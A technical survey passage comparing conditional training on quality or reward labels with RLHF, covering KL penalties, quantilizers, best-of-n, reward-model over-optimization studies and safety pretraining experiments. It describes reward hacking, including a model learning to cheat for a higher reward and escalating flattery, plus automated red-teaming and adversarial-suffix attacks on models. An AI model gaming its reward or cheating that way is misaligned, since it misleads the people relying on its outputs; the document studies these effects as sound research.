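$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{\pi_0(x)\;p(\text{good}\mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

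Here $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ is the probability that text $x$ gets the "good" label, and $p(\text{good})$ is the share of all text that gets it. The conditional distribution is also the base distribution multiplied by a factor and rescaled. Its base is the distribution of the text the developer labelled, which equals RLHF's $\pi_0$ only if the starting model wrote that text or matches its distribution exactly. With the same base, both methods give the same distribution when $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$.

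In an example from Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta=1$. Then $e^{r(x)}$ is that probability, and RLHF's optimum is exactly the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This is their Bayesian interpretation of RLHF, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is evidence that updates it.

A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. Suppose one text has a 90 percent chance of being inoffensive and another has 50 percent. At $\beta=1$, the update multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.8. At $\beta=0.25$, it multiplies them by $1.8^4$, or about 10.5, as if four independent judges had all called the text inoffensive. Hubinger and colleagues likewise describe a strong penalty as a modest update and a weak penalty as an update on a nearly certain observation.

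An ordinary reward model's scores reflect how often people prefer one text to another, rather than the logarithm of a probability. The 2-point difference in the earlier example means that people prefer the higher-scoring text 88 percent of the time, and at $\beta=1$ it multiplies that text's odds by 7.4.

The threshold labels of conditional training are a different kind of evidence, because $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ is always 1 or 0. RLHF would match this only if all acceptable texts had the same reward and all others had a reward of minus infinity. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention such a target distribution for a chatbot that must never curse. This distribution gives texts with curses zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

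### Three replies

Suppose the base model can give three replies to a prompt. Reply A has probability 0.70 and a reward of 0, B has probability 0.25 and a reward of 1, and C has probability 0.05 and a reward of 2. The developer labels a reply "good" if its reward is at least 1.

| Method | A | B | C | Average reward | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
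| Conditioning on "good" | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta=0.48$ | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

Conditioning on a threshold gives a KL divergence from the base model of $\log(1/p(\text{good}))$, where $p(\text{good})$ is the fraction of the base model's replies that earn the label. Here 30 percent of replies earn it, so the divergence is $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

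Conditioning removes A and leaves B five times as likely as C, just as in the base model. RLHF raises C's probability relative to B's because C scores higher. At $\beta=0.25$, RLHF produces C 91 percent of the time, against 17 percent for conditioning, partly because it has moved more than twice as far from the base model in KL divergence. At $\beta=0.48$, where the two methods have the same KL divergence from the base model, RLHF produces C 55 percent of the time. About half of the original gap therefore comes from stronger selection, and the rest comes from how the two methods weight the scores.

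If the scores are right, RLHF improves outputs more than conditioning does for the same KL divergence. Its optimum has the highest average reward of any distribution at that divergence, which is why it averages 1.43 and conditioning averages 1.17.

Now suppose C's score is a reward-model error. C might be a confident, well-written answer that is false and has a true value of 0. Only B then has any value, so the average true value equals B's probability. Conditioning gets 0.83. RLHF gets 0.34 at the same KL divergence from the base model. At $\beta=0.25$ it gets 0.08, which is worse than the base model's 0.25 even though the average reward-model score is much higher. Weakening the penalty helps at first because it shifts probability away from A, but B's probability peaks at 0.40 when $\beta$ is about 0.76, then falls as C's grows.

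The protection depends on the threshold. A developer who labels only replies with a reward of 2 as "good" gets C every time.

### Choosing what to request

When a model is trained on numerical rewards, the operator chooses the target reward. Sam Marks discusses three options in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post about decision transformers that keep learning from their own episodes.

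- **A fixed reward.** The operator picks a reward that would be good enough, such as 100, and keeps requesting it as the model improves. Marks compares this to a satisficer, a system that looks for an acceptable result and not for the best one.
- **A top percentile.** The operator requests, say, the 95th percentile of the rewards seen so far, and the target rises as the results improve. Marks calls this an implementation of a quantilizer, and it was the option he liked most.
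- **Exponential weighting.** The program favours higher rewards in proportion to $e^{\text{reward}}$. Marks thought this felt much more like an optimizer and was more nervous about its safety.

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by score. This includes the highest scores, whereas conditioning on exactly the 95th-percentile reward excludes them. Conditioning on "good" in the three-reply example is a quantilizer with $q=0.3$.

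By Bayes' rule, conditioning on "good" can make a text at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base model, whatever its score, because $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ can't exceed 1. This limit is what makes a quantilizer attractive, and RLHF's optimum doesn't have it. Suppose there is also a reply D that the base model gives once in a million times and that the reward model wrongly scores at 5. Conditioning on "good" raises D's probability to about 3.3 in a million, while RLHF's optimum at $\beta=0.25$ gives D about 75 percent of the time.

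The limit applies to a single choice from the base distribution and weakens as choices accumulate. A commenter on Marks's post objected that a series of actions, each drawn from a human-like distribution, can add up to a plan that no human would have followed. If a system makes ten choices, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. Repeated training has a similar effect. If each new model learned only from its predecessor's top 5 percent, three rounds would amount to selecting the top one in 8,000 of the original distribution. Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human examples.

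Another commenter argued that a quantilizer could still change its behaviour abruptly. If a model that usually earns about 100 discovered a way to cheat and earn 10,000, the commenter expected it to revise its beliefs about which rewards are possible and start aiming for 10,000 at once. Marks replied that the program computes the percentile from stored episodes, so the model does not choose the target. With 10,000 stored episodes, the top 5 percent contains 500, and only one of them involves cheating. A model that always cheated when asked for a top 5 percent reward would predict the other 499 badly. This answers the objection for the training procedure he had in mind, though cheating can still spread gradually as examples of successful cheating fill the top 5 percent.

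### Getting RLHF's optimum from a reward-conditioned model

In principle, exponential weighting reproduces RLHF exactly. Marks describes how to apply this weighting with a model that has learned to predict the reward first and then the text.

1. The program reads off the model's own probability $P(R)$ for each possible reward $R$.
2. It draws a reward with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R/\beta}$.
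3. It conditions the model on the reward it has drawn and samples a text.

Each text has only one reward, so its overall probability is its base probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescaled, which is its probability under $\pi^*$. With $\beta=0.25$ in the three-reply example, the program conditions on a reward of 2 in 91 percent of cases, a reward of 1 in 8 percent and a reward of 0 in the rest.

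Game-playing systems already used this kind of weighting. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) applies it to a model trained on a mixture of expert and non-expert play. At every step, the model draws a high but likely return instead of using one fixed by hand. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) uses the same formula. In games with random outcomes, high returns partly reflect luck, so the weighting no longer matches RLHF exactly.

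With this choice of target, conditioning on reward has the same optimum as RLHF, including the same 91 percent chance of giving C, so it is not inherently gentler. It was gentler in the three-reply example because the threshold was modest and all passing scores counted equally.

An operator can also request a reward that no example in the data earned. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero, so the data don't determine an answer and the result depends on how the network generalizes. In the three-reply example, requesting a reward of 3 might produce C or something incoherent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that too high a target may take a decision transformer outside the range of its data, and too low a target may make it imitate mediocre episodes. Marks acknowledges that on some tasks a very high request produced better results than any in the data, but expects almost every task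 to have a ceiling that the model can't pass without exploring. With only "good" and "bad" labels, the operator can't make such a request.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also select high-scoring text without changing the model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ replies, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The divergence from the base model is

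$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

if no two replies have the same score, and a little less if there are ties. It grows slowly. Sampling 60,000 replies costs only about 10 nats.

In the three-reply example, best-of-10 gives A 3 percent of the time, B 57 percent and C 40 percent. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is about 1.22 nats, almost the same as for conditioning on "good", and its probability for C is between those of conditioning and RLHF. Like a quantilizer, best-of-$n$ can make a reply at most $n$ times as likely as before, so reply D would appear at most ten times in a million here.

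Best-of-$n$ uses more computing power than a conditional model or an RLHF model because it generates $n$ replies to each prompt instead of one.

### Measuring over-optimization

True value also rises and then falls in real language models, as it does in the three-reply example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion weights, the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-$n$, and tracked the score the gold model gave the replies.

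The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d=a/b$. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

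Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though RL eventually reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods, because a model can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward. The equal-KL comparison in the three-reply example avoids this problem only because it uses exact optima.

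How far one can safely optimize also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the true improvement grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the base model brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation, both for best-of-$n$ and for a method that reweights the base model's replies.

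Their theoretical ceiling covers any method that uses the comparisons to choose replies, so within their model it would also apply to conditioning. The model assumes that the true rewards of different replies are independent, so a comparison gives no information about replies outside it. The theory is a simplification, because real reward models do generalize from one reply to another, but the close fit suggests that it is partly right.

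Training on a fixed dataset does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, Gao and colleagues' RL formula fit the results well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

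None of these three studies measured a model conditioned on reward. Marks proposed doing so by repeating earlier work on text summaries with a frozen reward model and measuring how quickly people judge the summaries to be getting worse. He expected exponential weighting to over-optimize much as RLHF does, and wanted to know whether a quantilizer would do better. The arithmetic suggests that it would when errors are rare and the threshold is modest, but this prediction is for ideal models.

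### What training actually reaches

Korbak, Perez and Buckley distinguish choosing a bad target distribution, for instance by trusting a faulty reward model, from failing to train a model that matches a good one. The formulas for $\pi^*$ and for the "good" label describe only the target distributions.

RLHF and conditional training each minimize a KL divergence between the model and its target distribution, but in opposite directions. RLHF minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi^*)$, which is averaged over the model's own samples. This heavily penalizes the model for writing texts that the target makes very unlikely, but only lightly for never writing some of the good ones. Conditional training averages over the training text instead, so it mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to texts that appear there. When a network can't match its target exactly, RLHF therefore tends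 to lose variety, while conditional training tends to produce some bad text.

Rare texts are difficult for both methods. In a dataset of 1,000 replies to the three-reply prompt, about 50 would be C, which is enough to learn from. Reply D would almost certainly be absent, so the conditional model would have no example of it, and an RLHF run would probably never sample it either. The 75 percent figure describes an optimum that a short training run would not reach. But RLHF can reach strange texts in small steps. If slightly flattering replies score well, they become more common, and the model starts to produce even more flattering ones, which score higher still. Conditional training on a fixed dataset can't do this unless the developer repeatedly adds the model's own output to the data.

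In practice, RLHF runs often stop well before the optimum. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments, so the optimum would be distribution collapse. The models did not reach it, partly because PPO limits how much the model changes at each update. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it acted much like stopping early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

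This complicates Korbak, Perez and Buckley's argument that RLHF works because it stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They point out that RL without the KL penalty degenerates, while a method that matches a similar target without RL gets comparable results. But the experiments with no penalty show that small updates and early stopping can achieve much of the penalty's effect. A commenter on the paper's forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, made a similar point about well-tuned PPO.

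Commenters there also disagreed about whether the Bayesian target is desirable. One argued that a model should usually give the single best answer, and that a developer who wants variety should reward variety. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying close to existing text then protects against bad feedback. In the three-reply example, following the first commenter's advice produces C every time, which is right if C's score is correct but the worst possible policy if C is worthless.

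## What happened when quality labels were added during pretraining?

The formulas for an ideal conditional model assume that the network learns exactly what each label means. The first large test with text used labels that the data already contained. For *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), researchers at Salesforce trained a language model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 GB of text. They put a control code before each stretch of text to name its source, such as Wikipedia, a book collection or a particular forum. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a horror story under one code and a customer review under another. Users could also ask for a review with a particular star rating, which was an early quality label. But most of the codes identified only where a text came from, so they could not separate good sentences from bad ones within the same source.

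### Scoring every sentence

Korbak and colleagues scored the training text itself. They trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million weights (the size of the smallest GPT-2), on 3.32 billion tokens. That is the right amount of text for a model of this size by the usual rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. They set three tasks.

| Task | Training text | What the scorer measures |
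|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | A classifier's probability that the text is toxic |
| Personal data | The same kind of documents | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files | Breaches of PEP8, the Python style guide, per character |

For personal data and Python style, a sentence or line was labelled "good" only if the scorer detected no problems. For toxicity, only about the safest 5 percent of sentences were labelled "good", so many harmless ones were labelled "bad". Earlier work had mostly labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual sentences or lines worked much better. They left 1 percent of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the models' general ability.

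They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores.

- **Filtering** removes documents with a poor average score and repeats the remaining ones until the model has seen as many tokens as the others.
- **Unlikelihood training** treats good sentences normally and lowers the probability of each token in a bad one. If the model gives such a token probability $p$, the quantity to maximize includes $\alpha\log(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect.
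- **Reward-weighted regression** trains on every sentence but multiplies its contribution by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its score.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same after subtracting an estimate of the score, so the weight depends on whether the text is better than expected.

The weight $e^{R/\beta}$ also appears in RLHF's optimum, so reward-weighted regression trains the model toward a similar distribution without sampling from it. In the toxicity experiment, $\beta$ was 1 and scores ran from −1 for certainly toxic text to 0 for clean text. Certainly toxic text therefore still counted 37 percent as much as clean text, whereas an ideal conditional model prompted for "good" text gives it no weight.

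### Less toxic text at little cost

The researchers tested each model by having it write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and running the same scorers on them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. General ability was harder to measure in models this small. The researchers used 4,096 texts written by GPT-3 to calculate the KL divergence between GPT-3 and each model, assuming that a model closer to GPT-3 is more capable. They acknowledge that this favours ordinary pretraining, because GPT-3 was made that way.

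None of the other four methods beat conditional training on both measures in any task. Filtering came closest and produced the cleanest Python, but it lost more general ability than any other method on Python style and personal data. The two weighted methods reduced bad output only slightly and still lost a good deal of ability. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks. With conditional training and filtering, the scores were still improving when training ended, so more labelled text would probably have improved them further.

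These results share a weakness because the program that labelled the training text also judged the output. If the toxicity classifier misses sarcastic insults, it can label them "good" in training and score them as clean in the test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in their over-optimization experiments by using a separate gold model to judge the results. The thirteenfold reduction shows that the model learned what the classifier measures, but how much the reduction matters to a human reader depends on how good the classifier is.

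### Prompts chosen to cause trouble

Unprompted text is an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also attacked the models. They used InstructGPT to write prompts likely to provoke offensive text, personal data or badly formatted code. They ran each prompt 512 times, then gave InstructGPT some of the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. They did this for ten rounds, and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

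After ten rounds of attacks, models trained with conditional training had average toxicity and personal data scores up to ten times lower than models trained with ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. No method made the models safe, because the attacks were still getting more successful in the last round.

The single most damaging prompts give a less flattering picture than the averages. Among the examples that the researchers print, the worst prompt for toxicity scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the conditional one. But the worst prompt for personal data scored 0.036 against the ordinary model and 0.058 against the conditional one, and for Python style the figures were 0.41 and 0.71. (The Python score also counts errors in the prompt.)

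The worst personal-data prompts for the conditional model were lists of invented email addresses. The attack program put the "good" label before these lists, but in training, a sentence with a detected email address always got the "bad" label, so the combination was very rare in the training data. The data therefore did not determine what should come next, as happens when a prompt requests a reward that no training example earned, and the model apparently continued the list.

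### What happened to the models' abilities

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on eight of these tasks and averaged the results.

| Pretraining method | Average after toxicity training | Average after personal-data training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
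| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining averaged 53.4. The gaps between conditional and ordinary training are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so conditional training doesn't seem to lower scores here. It also did slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage.

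The two weighted methods may have done poorly after toxicity training partly because of their settings. The researchers tuned the batch size separately for each method and ended up with batches 16 times larger for these two, so their models were updated a sixteenth as many times over the same number of tokens. In the personal-data experiment, all the methods used the same batch size, and the weighted methods did much better.

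Conditional training did worse at programming. The researchers used HumanEval, a set of coding problems with tests that check each solution, and counted how many problems a model could solve in 10 or 100 attempts. Ordinary pretraining beat nearly every other method, and only filtering matched it, at 100 attempts. Filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat conditional training. This is not very surprising, because the labels in this task described the code's layout and gave no information about whether it worked.

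Conditional training also reduced the variety of the models' vocabulary on the two prose tasks, though it did not make them much more repetitive. Some loss of variety is intended, since a request for "good" text excludes part of what the model has learned. This loss may also have hurt the HumanEval results, because at least one of a hundred attempts is more likely to work when the attempts vary.

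### Early labels or more labels?

Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels work better when used from the start of training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of their training and used labels only for the rest. The results on personal data were as follows.

| When the model saw labels | Average score for personal data |
|---|---|
| All 3.3 billion tokens | 0.0013 |
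| The last 1.6 billion tokens | 0.0018 |
| The last 0.3 billion tokens | 0.0023 |

The models trained with labels from the start also withstood attacks better. On personal data, such a model scored the same after ten rounds of attacks as a fine-tuned model did after one.

This fits the researchers' argument that unwanted behavior is hard to train away once a model has learned it. But the models that got labels earlier also got more of them, about ten times as many in the most extreme comparison, and the researchers conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. Separating timing from quantity would require giving two models the same number of labelled tokens, one early in training and the other late.

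Adding labels late also made both the model's output and its general ability noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, because the control tokens were new to it. Recovery therefore took up about a third of the shortest fine-tuning run. Even that run used 10 percent of the training budget, far more than developers usually devoted to fine-tuning at the time.

The most important limitation is that all the published fine-tuning runs used supervised learning. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they left it out of the paper because those runs did worse than supervised fine-tuning. RL may have been a poor fit for the tasks, or they may not have found the right settings for a model of 124 million weights. Their results therefore show that labels during pretraining beat both plain imitation and the same labels added later, but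 not that conditional training beats RLHF.

### Toxicity labels in larger models

Within months, Google applied the idea to a leading commercial model, PaLM 2, released in May 2023. The model had control tokens for toxicity, which Synced (2023), a technology news site, described as a way to control toxicity when the model is in use. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google labelled only a fraction of the pretraining data and still got good results. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining dataset, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, but did not publish the threshold, the length of the passages it scored, or enough detail about the tokens for others to reproduce the method.

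Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) published a much fuller test in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion weights on up to 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each. That is about 300 billion tokens, some 90 times as much text as Korbak and colleagues used. They used Perspective API to score each sample's toxicity from 0 to 1. They then labelled most samples that scored at least 0.5 as toxic and many of those below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left the rest unlabelled.

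The experiment tested two kinds of label, a number such as "toxicity: 0.1" and an ordinary sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." For comparison, another model was trained on filtered data, in which cleaner samples replaced the 4 percent that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity.

The test used about 100,000 openings of web texts. Each model continued each opening 25 times, and the researchers counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. On average across model and data sizes, filtering reduced this rate by 17 percent and the sentence labels by 61 percent. Accuracy on five standard language tasks stayed about the same, and the labelled models became slightly better at recognizing offensive text.

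Nearly all of that reduction depended on requesting non-toxic text. Without the request, the reduction from sentence labels fell by about 54 percentage points to around 7 percent, less than filtering achieved. About 65 percent of the samples had no label, so the model had plenty of unlabelled text to imitate when a prompt had no label. The label must therefore be in every prompt. A developer can easily ensure this in a public chatbot, but anyone with a copy of the weights can leave the label out.

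The comparison with filtering also uses two different thresholds. The filter kept everything that scored below 0.5, whereas the request for non-toxic text referred to samples that scored below 0.1. A filter set at 0.1 might have come closer to the labelled model, but it would have discarded about 65 percent of the corpus. Labels, by contrast, let a developer set a demanding standard for the output without giving up most of the training data.

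### Warning tags in Safety Pretraining

By 2025, developers were more worried about models that help people do harm than about toxic language, which is a fairly simple problem. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights and tested how often the models complied with requests for things like malware or fraud. The researchers changed the pretraining data in four ways.

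- **Rewriting.** Another language model rewrote moderately harmful web pages so that they explained the subject responsibly, for instance as a parent's answers to a child.
- **Refusals.** It turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone asks for help with the harmful activity and an assistant declines.
- **Moral education.** It turned those conversations into articles that explain why the activity is wrong.
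- **Tagging.** In text that a classifier had judged unsafe, the researchers inserted a special warning token at random places, at a rate of 5 percent of the text's length. Safe text never contained it.

Unlike the "good" label, the tag is not requested when the model generates text. A procedure called SafeBeam instead steers generation away from text after which the model predicts the tag.

1. The program keeps several candidate replies at once and extends each of them with a number of likely next tokens.
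2. For each extended candidate, it reads off the model's probability that the next token would be the warning tag.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probability.
4. From the others, it keeps those that the model considers most likely overall, and returns to step 1.

This resembles best-of-$n$ sampling with the model as its own judge, except that the program selects after every token rather than after the full reply.

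The researchers measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded right after pretraining, after ordinary instruction and safety tuning, and after further training on school mathematics problems. The last stage matters because fine-tuning on harmless data often undoes a model's safety training.

| Model | After pretraining | After safety tuning | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
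| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Right after safety tuning, all three models looked almost perfect. The mathematics training then brought back most of the standard model's bad behaviour, but much less of it in the other two models. This supports Korbak and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning hides what a model learned in pretraining without removing it.

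Maini and colleagues added their changes one at a time and repeated the test after the mathematics training. The model trained on raw data complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests. Training only on the safest text raised this to 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6 percent, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding the moral education lowered it to 23.0 percent. None of these steps used a label. The tag and SafeBeam together account for the remaining drop, from 23.0 to 8.3 percent.

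That is the largest single step, but it combines changes to the training data and to text generation. SafeBeam needs the tag to work, but it also replaces random sampling with a search for likely replies, which could affect the results even without a tag. Comparing SafeBeam with a version of the same search that ignores the tag would measure the tag's own contribution.

The researchers also tried adding the tag only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. After the mathematics training, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded against this model, compared with about 8 percent for the model with tags in pretraining. They take this as evidence that the tag has to be there from the start. But the model with tags in pretraining had also been trained on the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral education, which had already brought the rate down to 23 percent. Compared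 with models that had the same pretraining data without the tag, adding it late removed roughly a quarter of the successful attacks and adding it early removed nearly two thirds, so early tagging still looks better, but by a smaller margin than the 30 and 8 percent figures suggest.

Training only on safe text did harm here, while Korbak and colleagues found filtering to be one of the best methods, but they measured something different. Their main test in 2023 was whether a model wrote offensive text unprompted, and a model that has seen few insults rarely writes one. Refusing a request for malware requires recognizing it as harmful, and Maini and colleagues suggest that a model without any experience of harmful text never learns how to respond to it. If they are right, keeping the bad text and labeling it helps a model learn to refuse harmful requests, as well as preserving general knowledge.

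### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same data and model size. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. The researchers added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never.

The best time to introduce the tags depended on how the model generated text. With SafeBeam, models were generally safest when the tags were present from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, introducing them after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining gave the safest models before and after instruction tuning, and models that started at around 20 percent stayed safest after the mathematics training. Training on safe text alone was a poor choice with either method.

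The pattern for SafeBeam had one exception, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Against this attack, the SafeBeam models that started after 20 or 60 percent were much more robust than those that started at once. With ordinary sampling, timing made no clear difference.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that labels work best from the start. In Korbak and colleagues' late-label runs, the models trained first on unfiltered text and later had to unlearn the bad behavior they had picked up. Sam and colleagues' models trained first on safe text, so they had less to unlearn. But their experiment has the same problem of separating timing from quantity, because a model that starts late sees fewer rewritten pages, refusals and tags. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that quantity alone can't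 explain the results, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of such data.

The study also provides some evidence about the effect of the tag by itself, because the researchers trained one set of models with the rewritten pages and refusals but no tags. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test how easily it could tell safe text from harmful text. Starting earlier made the two slightly easier to separate in the models without tags, and the effect was larger in the models with tags. The separation was cleanest in the models that had tags from the beginning.

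The tag changes what the network represents, and this probably helps SafeBeam, which relies on the model's estimate of where a tag would appear. But the tag did not reliably improve the model's behavior under ordinary sampling, where the models that separated harmful text most cleanly were not the safest. A network can represent the fact that a text is harmful and still write it, since predicting harmful text well requires much the same knowledge as avoiding it.

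The changes did not reduce the models' general ability. On seven standard tests, models given the full treatment from the start averaged 37.2 percent, and those trained only on safe text averaged 36.1 percent. The largest gap was on trivia questions, 12.7 percent against 6.0 percent. With SafeBeam, starting early made the models refuse slightly more harmless requests, but the replies they did give were more often helpful.

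### Labels for learning, and documents without labels

Labels can also help a model learn faster, even if nobody uses them afterwards. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address in front of its text, an idea close to CTRL's. They removed the addresses for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched ordinary pretraining on standard tests with a third less data. Putting Wikipedia's address in front of a prompt also made the output less harmful, although nobody had scored the training text for harm.

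Ending conditional training with a stage without labels is useful for getting normal output when no label is given, but it may weaken the separation that the labels were meant to create. If that stage includes bad text, the model can learn to produce such text when the label is missing. This hardly matters when the labels are web addresses, because they only help the model interpret the training text.

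A rival approach changes how the training text portrays AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. They reasoned that a language model playing the part of an AI assistant will draw on descriptions of AI assistants in its training text. The added documents lowered the models' score on a test of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later instruction tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it.

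The refusals and moral education in *Safety Pretraining* similarly add examples of the behaviour the developer wants, and they need no special token when the model is used. This avoids the problem NVIDIA's researchers found, where most of the benefit disappeared without the request. But the developer has to imagine the relevant situations and write documents about them, whereas a scorer can label existing web text. The two methods can be combined, as they were in the model that produced the 8.3 percent result.

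## How did reward labels in fine-tuning compare with RLHF?

Korbak and colleagues published no comparison with reinforcement learning, but between 2022 and 2024 several groups fine-tuned pretrained models on data with reward labels and compared the results with PPO or with finished RLHF models. Most reported that reward labels worked at least as well.

Some of these groups labelled a fixed set of replies. Others had the model write new replies, scored them and added them to the training data, often many times. Repeatedly sampling and scoring new replies is a large part of RLHF, so a good result from a method that does this is weaker evidence that developers could do without reinforcement learning.

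### Good and bad replies side by side

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, trained on a fixed dataset. They put two replies to the same prompt into one training sequence, with a few words of feedback before each. For example, a request to explain neural networks to a child might be followed by "Bad:" and a poor answer, then "Good:" and a better one. Other templates reverse the order or use longer phrases, such as "a worse summary". The model learns to predict the replies but not the feedback words. After training, the "Good" label is included in the prompt and the model writes the answer.

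Ordinary conditional training shows the model one labelled reply at a time, but this method shows it two replies to the same prompt, so it can see what the better one changed. Because the two replies are often very similar, the model could lower its training loss just by copying the earlier one. To discourage this, the researchers randomly hid up to 5 percent of the earlier tokens.

They used two public base models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and OPT, and three public sets of human preferences, covering dialogues, summaries of forum posts and answers to questions. They tuned PPO and its reward model for the best results they could get, and tuned the other baselines too. 75 hired raters compared pairs of outputs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the raters preferred each method, and the rest were ties.

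| Opponent of Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: opponent | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |
| One label per reply | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| Imitation of preferred replies only | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |

Raters clearly preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO. They also preferred it to ordinary conditional training, which uses one label per reply, by nearly the same margins. This suggests that they would have rated ordinary conditional training and PPO about equally, although they never compared the two directly. On the automatic measures, PPO scored higher than ordinary conditional training, but only slightly for summaries, which were scored by word overlap with a reference summary.

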